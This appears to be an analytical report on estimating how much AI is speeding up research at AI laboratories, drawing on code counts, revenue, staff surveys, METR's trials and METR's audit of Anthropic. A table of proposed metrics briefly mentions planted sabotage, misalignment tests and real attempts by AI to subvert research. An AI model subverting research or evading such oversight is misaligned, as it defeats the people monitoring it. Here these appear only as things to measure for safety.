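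Kwa replies that output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. A change in verbosity is unlikely to explain that part of the rise. The reply addresses length well but usefulness less well, because people will write more code for small benefits as code becomes easier to produce. Some of the new code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn money without advancing research.

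The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. They may instead code with agents because it is more enjoyable than other work or more visible to managers, although Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code. AI may also speed up routine code far more than the critical code in a large training run. Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5, and he thinks it is probably above 2, but others at METR disagree with him. The range from 1.6 to 2.8 seems a fairer summary of what the eightfold figure can support, and it would be wider if α could vary.

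Uplift for researchers is also larger than the resulting speed-up in AI progress, because progress depends on computing power too. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb that estimates the speed-up by raising labour uplift to the power 0.55, so a 2.8-fold uplift speeds up progress 1.8-fold. By the same rule, researchers would have to produce 3.5 times as much for progress to double. Under Todd's stronger discount, a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity speeds up progress about 1.2-fold.

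### Field studies of code and finished work

Data from companies outside the AI laboratories can help check whether more activity leads to more results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a firm that had ordered its engineers to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold, so new staff do not explain the rise.

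Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold. Each doubling of spending therefore came with roughly 13% more pull requests. At that ratio, the fourfold rise in the median OpenAI researcher's use between mid-August and October would correspond to only 28% more pull requests. Pull request counts may also overstate the work done, since developers can meet a target for pull requests by splitting one change into two.

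Turning pull requests into a finished product takes further work, and the bottleneck formula predicts a smaller gain for the finished product. If coding is 36% of the work and AI makes only that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole project runs 1.3 times as fast.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found no clear gain in finished work from AI agents when they analysed records from more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and merge requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams closed planned tasks and major features did not change significantly. The tasks had not become larger or more complex. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of requests on which reviewers asked for corrections nearly doubled.

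A statistically insignificant result could still hide a small gain. If coding is 30% of the work and becomes 1.3 times as fast, the formula predicts only 7% more finished tasks, which ordinary variation between companies could obscure. Anthropic's eightfold rise is also far outside the range of these studies, and its engineers had better models and more practice. The field evidence is therefore a strong reason to discount the laboratories' counts, but forecasters cannot use it to calculate how large the discount should be.

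### What other metrics would add

The 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would fill many of these gaps.

| Metric | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Early evidence of which work AI could take over |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still improve the result |
| Planted sabotage in test workflows | How often oversight systems catch it |
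| Misalignment tests | How much supervision the models need |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | The rate of efficiency gains |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains by team and type of task |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences the direction of research |
| Researchers' time by activity | Where the bottlenecks are |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | The quality of the work |
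| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | The need for oversight in practice |
| Number of researchers and spread of performance | Whether fewer people can do the same work |
| Computing power by use | Any shift toward running agents internally |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from staff to machines |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much autonomy the company allows |

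Time records and defect rates would probably help forecasters most. Time records would show whether coding takes up 17% or 83% of a researcher's day, which would settle much of the argument about substitution. Defect rates would let a forecaster discount the code for mistakes. Both are hard to collect, because tracking software raises privacy concerns and a company has to separate AI's work from its staff's before it can count AI's errors.

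The figures on computing power are easier to compile, but company policy can change them abruptly. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Someone who saw only the Astra figures would have inferred a collapse in research activity. Computing's share of spending is also ambiguous, because any larger training run raises it, whether or not AI is doing more of the research.

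Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, and that progress may respond to automation very unevenly. Under the bottleneck formula, for example, research would run 20 times as fast if AI did 95% of the work instantly, and 100 times as fast if it did 99%. That rise of four percentage points would look minor on a chart of automation, but it would multiply the pace by five.

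### Revenue

Revenue is Todd's favourite benchmark. He considers it the hardest to game because customers pay only if they expect something useful. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This looks like an acceleration even on a log scale.

Most of it could come from a change in which company dominates the total. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times. In the table, OpenAI starts with 9 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows 10-fold.

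| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | n/a |
| 1 | 32 | 10 | 42 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 210 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 386 | 1,000 | 1,386 | 6.6-fold |

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grows at a faster rate each year, although neither company's own growth rate is rising. Combined growth would eventually approach 10-fold a year if Anthropic could keep its pace, but some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and fewer of those remain as Anthropic's share rises. A forecaster should therefore model each company separately and add the results, rather than extrapolate the total.

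Annualised rates also need to be read with care. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. If growth then returned to its usual pace of 10-fold a year, revenue would finish the year at about 17 times its starting level. Todd doubts the faster rate can last, because there is not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

Revenue also depends on many things besides capability. Companies can raise prices, add salespeople or run short of chips, and customers may take months to build a new model into their work. When demand exceeds the supply of chips, some of that demand raises the price of computing power rather than revenue. That price had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Sales are better evidence than lines of code that AI is useful to somebody, but they are weak evidence about its use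 inside a laboratory, where the researchers are not paying customers.

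## Staff surveys and controlled trials of productivity

Usage logs and code counts record what researchers do with AI, but not what they would have done without it. Laboratories ask their staff to estimate the difference, and the answers tend to be much higher than estimates from other evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's code counts for the second quarter of that year support an uplift of about 1.6 to 2.8 times.

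### What the laboratories asked

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 risk report | 16 staff | Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | 11 initially said this was unlikely |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | How much greater is your output with Claude Mythos Preview? | Median of about 4 times |
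| Anthropic, October 2026 | Users of its best internal model, in informal Slack polls | How productive are you compared with working without AI? | Average of about 12 times |
| OpenAI, November 2026 report | 101 research staff | What would you give up to keep your coding agents for three months? | Median of 40% of team headcount, or 30% of team computing power |
| OpenAI, November 2026 report | 28 researchers | Would you rather have the newest internal model, or a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model? | 27 chose the newest model |

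Anthropic's 4 is a median and its 12 is an average, so the two figures don't establish a threefold rise in seven months. If nine people answer 4 and a tenth answers 84, the median is 4 and the average is 12. The Indian Express gives a better comparison, reporting that the October gain was double what staff had described a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Informal polls also tend to attract enthusiasts. Suppose AI makes a quarter of the staff 20 times as productive and the rest twice as productive, so the true average is 6.5. If the first group is three times as likely to answer, it supplies half of the answers, and the poll's average is 11.

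METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence. It had already questioned whether staff can judge AI's effect on their own work, and in its November report, which Mowshowitz quotes, it calls the self-reports "challenging to interpret". METR found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is only weak support for a doubling, since staff would probably report large gains whether the pace had risen 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

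OpenAI asked about trade-offs instead of multiples. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the sample of 101. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, a team that keeps its agents and loses a share *h* of its people produces (1 − *h*) × uplift, compared with 1 for the full team without agents. The two are equal when:

uplift = 1 / (1 − *h*)

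An answer of 40% therefore implies an uplift of about 1.7. Researchers who believed their uplift was 4 should have been willing to give up 75% of their team, and those who believed it was 12 should have given up 92%. The answer on computing power, a 30% cut, implies an uplift of only 1.3 if output equals labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, in line with the rule of thumb that Kwa borrows.

These conversions are rough. Researchers may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, even hypothetically, which would make the implied uplift too low. But a team that has planned its projects around agents would be worse off after suddenly losing them than a team that never had them, which would make the implied uplift too high. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 12 is large enough to suggest that the form of the question greatly affects the answer.

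Infobae reports that nearly all the researchers preferred the newest model to an engineer, but this is weak evidence of how large the gain is. If an engineer adds half a researcher's output, the 27 who preferred the model only had to believe that it adds more than half a researcher's output compared with a 2024 model.

### METR's objections to the February survey

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey of 16 staff in detail. Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The survey's central question was whether the model could take over the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

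The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR considered this a significant flaw, because a company that wants to show that a risk is very low needs to distinguish between those estimates.

METR's other significant concern about the survey was that respondents might be poorly calibrated. Its own trials had made it sceptical that people can accurately report how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that they could judge how much a model might achieve with better tools when they had spent little time with the model.

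METR classed several other problems as minor. Anthropic mentioned ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that brings stricter safeguards, in the survey's title, and told staff in the opening that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The central question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

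The survey also had only 16 respondents. Five of them (31%) initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", and the 95% confidence interval for a random sample of that size is about 14% to 56%.

Anthropic then contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up on only one kind of answer can bias the result. Suppose 4 of 16 people believe a model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey records 6 yes answers, 3 of them mistaken. If the company questions only those 6 people, it corrects the 3 mistaken yes answers but never finds the person who said no by mistake, so it reports 3 yes answers instead of 4.

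One of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a no.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own test results and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording, a description of how much access each respondent had to the model, and either a "<1%" option or a free choice of percentage. Forecasters could also later score percentages against what happened.

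### The 2025 trial

METR's doubts about self-reports come mainly from a randomised controlled trial it ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

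According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers picked tasks from their own to-do lists and split large projects into pieces of an hour or two. Before they knew whether they could use AI on a task, they estimated how long it would take. They then recorded their screens and reported their times. METR compared how far the actual times exceeded the estimates with and without AI. The developers knew when they were using AI, which no trial of this kind can avoid.

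| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on completion time | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.6 times |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.6 times |
| Developers, beforehand | 24% shorter | 1.3 times |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25 times |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84 times |

METR examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards. The slowdown persisted across its analyses, although METR could not entirely rule out that the experimental set-up had affected the result.

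The slowdown result is dated, since the models are now several generations old. Developers who know a large project thoroughly may also have had less to gain from AI than people starting something new. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because they got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done similar work both with and without AI.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

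The bias from withheld tasks can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes five of them four times as fast and the other five 1.25 times as fast, so all ten take 5.25 hours with AI, an overall speed-up of 1.9. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, METR measures a speed-up of only 1.25. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

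Timing each task is also misleading when people run several agents at once. A developer might start four tasks together, each of which would take an hour by hand, and finish them all two hours later. Each task would seem to take twice as long with AI, even though the developer did four hours of work in two. This would be a serious problem at OpenAI, where more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at the same time by mid-October 2026.

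METR has looked for methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. A study by Amy Deng, described in METR's *Notes*, used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff's Claude Code sessions to put an upper bound on the productivity gain. The method can give only an upper bound because agents probably do some work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

A laboratory could instead randomise which model its researchers use, giving them the newest on some days and its predecessor on others. More people would probably accept this than a ban on AI. The trial would measure the gain from one model generation to the next, which is close to what a forecaster needs, although it would not measure the total uplift from AI.

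Such a trial could be small if the gain were large. Suppose the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 0.6 after adjusting for the developers' own estimates. With 40 independent tasks split evenly between the two models, a measured doubling in speed would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.9 times.

### Correcting survey answers with a trial

To turn self-reports into estimates of real uplift, an analyst can ask the participants in a trial how much AI helped them and compare their answers with the measured effect. A simple model of the relationship is:

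ln(true uplift) = *a* + *b* × ln(reported uplift)

Here *a* is a constant bias and *b* is how strongly true uplift rises with reported uplift. An analyst could estimate both from a trial with a wide range of reported and measured uplifts. The averages from METR's 2025 trial provide only one point, a reported uplift of 1.25 and a measured uplift of 0.84, so the analyst has to assume one parameter to calculate the other.

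If *b* is 1, people always overstate their uplift by the same factor, which in the trial was 1.25 / 0.84, or about 1.5. But the developers' error could instead be a fixed share of the time the work takes without AI. They believed AI had cut that time by 20%, when it had added 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. Both corrections fit the trial exactly but give very different results for Anthropic's surveys.

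| Reported uplift | Divided by 1.5 | With 39 points added back to the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (2025 trial) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 (March 2026) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 (Mythos 5) | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 12 (October 2026) | 8.1 | 2.1 |

For March, the two results fall almost exactly at the ends of the 1.6 to 2.8 range from Anthropic's code counts, so those counts don't help in choosing between the corrections. For October, the results differ nearly fourfold. The trial has no data on people who report a twelvefold gain, so any correction for them extrapolates far beyond what the trial measured.

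Even a well-estimated correction may not apply to later tools and users. The 2025 developers had moderate experience with AI and mostly worked alongside it in an editor, whereas laboratory staff now leave agents to work alone for hours. Experience may have made people better at judging how much AI helps them, but someone who has not written code by hand for a year also finds it harder to imagine working without AI. Staff at an AI company may also want to believe in its product, which the open-source developers had no such motive to do. A forecaster who uses the 2025 correction should therefore widen the uncertainty around it, and a laboratory that relies on surveys should run a new trial with each major change in tools.

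### From one researcher to the whole laboratory

Even an accurate estimate of one person's uplift could be a poor guide to how much faster the laboratory makes progress. People tend to think of the tasks they use AI for most. By the bottleneck formula, a twelvefold gain on tasks that used to fill 40% of the working week makes the whole week only about 1.6 times as productive.

Extra output is also worth less than the original if researchers do the most promising work first. Suppose a researcher who used to run one experiment a week now runs 12, and each is worth 80% as much as the one before. The 12 together are worth only 4.7 times as much as the first, so the researcher would report a 12-fold gain if they counted experiments but less than a fivefold gain if they considered the value of the results.

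Individual gains do not simply add up either, because researchers share computing power and one person's 12 experiments may delay a colleague's. Someone also has to decide which results belong in the next model.

If every researcher really had an uplift of 12, progress would speed up about 3.9-fold under Kwa's rule of thumb, which is above METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic. The comparison is not quite fair to the staff, because the 12 applies only to users of the best internal model, and much of what they did with it in October will show up only in later models. But it illustrates how entering a self-reported multiple directly into a capability forecast would mislead.

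### Whether surveys can at least show a trend

Despite these problems, surveys can be useful. A laboratory can run one in a day, whereas a trial takes months and may test a model that has been replaced by the time the results arrive. Surveys can also cover parts of research that have no benchmark.

OpenAI interviewed researchers about where their ideas came from. Those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people. The interviews involved few people, and memory and pride can distort such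 accounts, but success rates and counts of merged code would not have shown this shift.

Defenders of the surveys can also argue that the change in the answers over time matters more than their level. If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, that factor cancels out when a forecaster compares two periods, so a rise in reported uplift from 6 to 12 is a real doubling.

The 2025 trial counts against this argument, because the developers only had to rank two conditions and got the order wrong. However, the two speeds were fairly close. The developers' estimates were too high by a factor of 1.5, so a reported rise of 50% or less could be entirely error, but a reported doubling is harder to dismiss. Surveys, METR's follow-up and Anthropic's code counts also all indicate that AI helped developers more in 2026 than in early 2025. The ranking is probably right for changes this large.

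The growth rate, which matters more for a forecast, is much less certain. Suppose the reported uplift rises from 6 to 12 while the typical overstatement grows from a factor of 1.5 to 2. The true uplift rises only from 4 to 6, a gain of 50% instead of the reported 100%. The overstatement could change this much if different people answered the survey, if its wording changed, or if staff gradually forgot how long their work used to take.

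Surveying more people would not remove this bias. If about two-thirds of answers lie within a factor of 2.2 of the median, a random sample of 130 people with a median answer of 4 has a 95% interval of roughly 3.4 to 4.7, which is already narrower than the plausible bias. A laboratory would learn more by asking the same people the same question every quarter, publishing the median and the spread, and running a small trial alongside to check whether the overstatement had changed.

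## An outside audit of one laboratory's internal data

Index scores, code counts and staff surveys are each weak evidence of how fast a laboratory is progressing, but someone who can see all of them at one company can check them against each other. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

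### What METR saw

Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it received. Besides benchmark scores for internal models, it covered:

- sample tasks from the benchmarks, and what agents spent on them
- the history of algorithmic efficiency, and of how strong models were after each main stage of training
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and records that credited progress to particular staff
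- code counts, spending on agents, and surveys of AI uplift by team
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

Anthropic also shared its own forecasts of a future model's metrics with METR. METR's team met frequently with the two researchers it considered most knowledgeable about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this date puts a model Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Using it therefore reduces the risk of placing unreleased models too early on the chart.

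The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

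METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. How these pressures would affect the result is unclear. A finding of rapid progress brings Anthropic closer to costly safety commitments, but it might also appeal to investors, and the company was weeks from selling shares to the public.

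### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
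|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up? | The ratio of index slopes, its interval, and results under other assumptions | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much is due to AI? | A guess of about 80%, with some comments from researchers | Most of the reasoning behind the guess |
| Will it continue? | A general view of bottlenecks | Details of the bottlenecks and of the forecasts |

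Outsiders can partly test the answer to the first question because other developers' scores are public. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. For the other two questions, readers have to decide how much they trust METR.

Publishing all the evidence would still have left questions open. According to a German translation on uncutnews.ch, METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. But with access to the evidence, outside experts could have tried interpretations that METR had not considered.

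### From a faster index to a cause

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and much of AI progress comes from steadily increasing computing power. Doubling the pace would probably require some other input to grow a great deal. METR therefore had to work out which input had grown.

Training compute was the easiest possible cause of a speed-up to rule out. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but steady growth produces a steady trend, so only faster growth could explain a speed-up. In the example from Anthropic's safety policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, doubling the pace of progress would require computing power to grow 27-fold in a year. Growth anywhere near that would be obvious in the company's records, which METR saw, so METR's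 confidence on this point is reasonable.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a narrower objection about compute. After allowing for a one-off gain from Mythos's unusually large training run, he finds that the index scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the scores were only the part left public. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. For readers limited to the public evidence, however, Ord's objection remains unanswered and 1.4 is still a plausible figure.

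Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. By Kwa's rule of thumb, Anthropic would need 3.5 times as many equally productive researchers to double its pace. Only hiring above the earlier trend could explain the speed-up, because the old rate already includes the effect of hiring along that trend. Testing this explanation requires headcount figures, which METR had but readers do not.

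METR also considered whether a new source of data or a research breakthrough caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, these and a hiring spree might have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. This argument works well against a single breakthrough or batch of data, which would improve the next model or two and then leave progress at its old rate. It is weaker against hiring, since new staff keep contributing after their first year, and it would fail if Anthropic had made several breakthroughs in a row.

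Some of the direct evidence that AI is the cause comes from interviews. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more. Another had seen promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and does not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but they described early signs of autonomous work in several parts of the process.

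Rodriguez adds that the speed-up began in October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's share grew later, which weakens the timing as evidence that AI caused the speed-up. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is consistent with METR's view, since nearly all of its rise came after February 2026.

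METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1, and without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. In that case, progress with AI is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it.

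As a rough check on this, the code counts support an uplift for researchers of about 1.6 to 2.8, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 under Kwa's rule. If the total speed-up is 2, AI's share of the increase is between 46% and 86%. METR's 80% is near the top of this range, but the counts date from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's staff have since gained better models. The public evidence is thus consistent with AI being the main cause, but other factors could also explain about half of the speed-up.

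### How wide the range should be

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio of index slopes. It gives a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for its overall judgement of how fast Anthropic is actually improving its models on well-specified tasks.

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models in the fit or from METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produced the ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores can't be used to tell which assumption is right. In reaching its judgement, METR also has to allow for the possibility that the benchmarks are a poor sample of well-specified tasks.

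On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, METR's overall range is about a third wider than its confidence interval. If the additional errors are independent of the errors in the scores, they amount to a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. That allowance is small, since the assumption about difficulty alone can move the ratio from 1.9 to 1.1. METR must have had other reasons to doubt the lowest values, some of which are presumably in the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

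The two ranges also differ in how firmly METR states them. It wrote that it "would not be surprised" by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, which leaves room for values outside the range. If a forecaster treats 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval on a logarithmic scale, the matching 95% interval is roughly 1.0 to 3.7, which barely excludes no acceleration. Either way, the centre is close to 2, so the chance that Anthropic has at least doubled its pace is about even.

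The doubling is the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project. Readers cannot tell from the public version what range the others would have given.

### Bottlenecks over the next year

Forecasts based on these results also depend on whether the faster pace can continue. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithmic progress, compute for training or experiments, or data. It concluded there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, and Rodriguez reports that METR could not rule out a much higher pace within six months.

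METR also admitted that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident in its current view. More information might have changed that view again, which is a good reason for caution. If a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that a serious bottleneck will appear within a year, and an 11-week review would detect 60% of such bottlenecks in advance, finding none lowers the probability to 21%. If the review would detect only 30%, the probability falls to 32%.

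Some bottlenecks may also go unnoticed until progress speeds up further. Suppose that 20% of the time needed to develop a new model is spent on waiting that AI cannot shorten. When the project runs twice as fast, this waiting takes up 40% of its time. Staff might regard that as a nuisance, but it also prevents the project from ever running more than five times as fast as it originally did. Anthropic redacted METR's detailed analysis, so readers cannot tell whether METR looked for such limits.

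### The estimates from August to November

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covered the period up to July 15. Over the following 12 weeks, several other estimates of Anthropic's acceleration appeared. Two were in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that a laboratory publishes with a new model.

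| Source | Date in 2026 | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, public version | August 14 | Less than 2 |
| Risk report, private version | August | 1.97, as METR calculated from one indicator |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | By early November | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment | November 5 | 1.9 |

The rising figures in the last three rows are not evidence that the acceleration itself was increasing. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit, so it is compatible with all the other figures. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer internal models to the data. The highest figure, 1.97, is one of the oldest and came from a different indicator.

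The public and private versions of the risk report would have led readers to quite different forecasts. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

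METR is right about this, because a true figure of 1.2 would also have been less than 2. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and the public sentence was consistent with that. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. The errors in METR's estimate are also far too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

A difference in definition may explain part of the gap. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had not made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 is the overall pace relative to the earlier pace, so it includes the effects of hiring and every other cause. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own factor is about 1.7, and Anthropic's public statement would still be correct. However,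 the threshold in Anthropic's policy applies to the overall rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

The unreleased models also made it harder to treat Mythos as a single jump and project growth at the old rate from there. Outsiders could not have made this correction in time by following product launches, because Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August but had no plans to release it. Its staff were also using internal models well before METR's report described their scores.

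### The early-warning threshold

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence than in February, partly because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

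These two conclusions are compatible. The threshold concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while the risk depends on what the existing models can do and how they behave. A laboratory's pace of improvement could double while its current models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is when an early warning is useful.

METR had been much more critical in May, when it reviewed the February risk report. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate the work completely. Six months later, METR found a situation of that kind, with AI mainly assisting people and progress about twice as fast.

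Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. She read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy as implying that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Anthropic's public position changed within days. Zinner reports that the company's amended prospectus for investors said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic filed a second amendment announcing that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

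### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, responded the day METR published its assessment. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other laboratories "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

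This is a good argument for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding summary figures, such as a range for AI's contribution at each stage of training, which would do little to help a competitor copy the work. McCandlish called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report and, if necessary, subpoena Anthropic. Confidential disclosure to officials would let more people check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details, although the public would still have to rely on others' judgement.

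McCandlish also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish new safety and security measures and its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stood against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful to forecasters if it included dated index scores for the internal models, because outsiders could then fit the slopes themselves.

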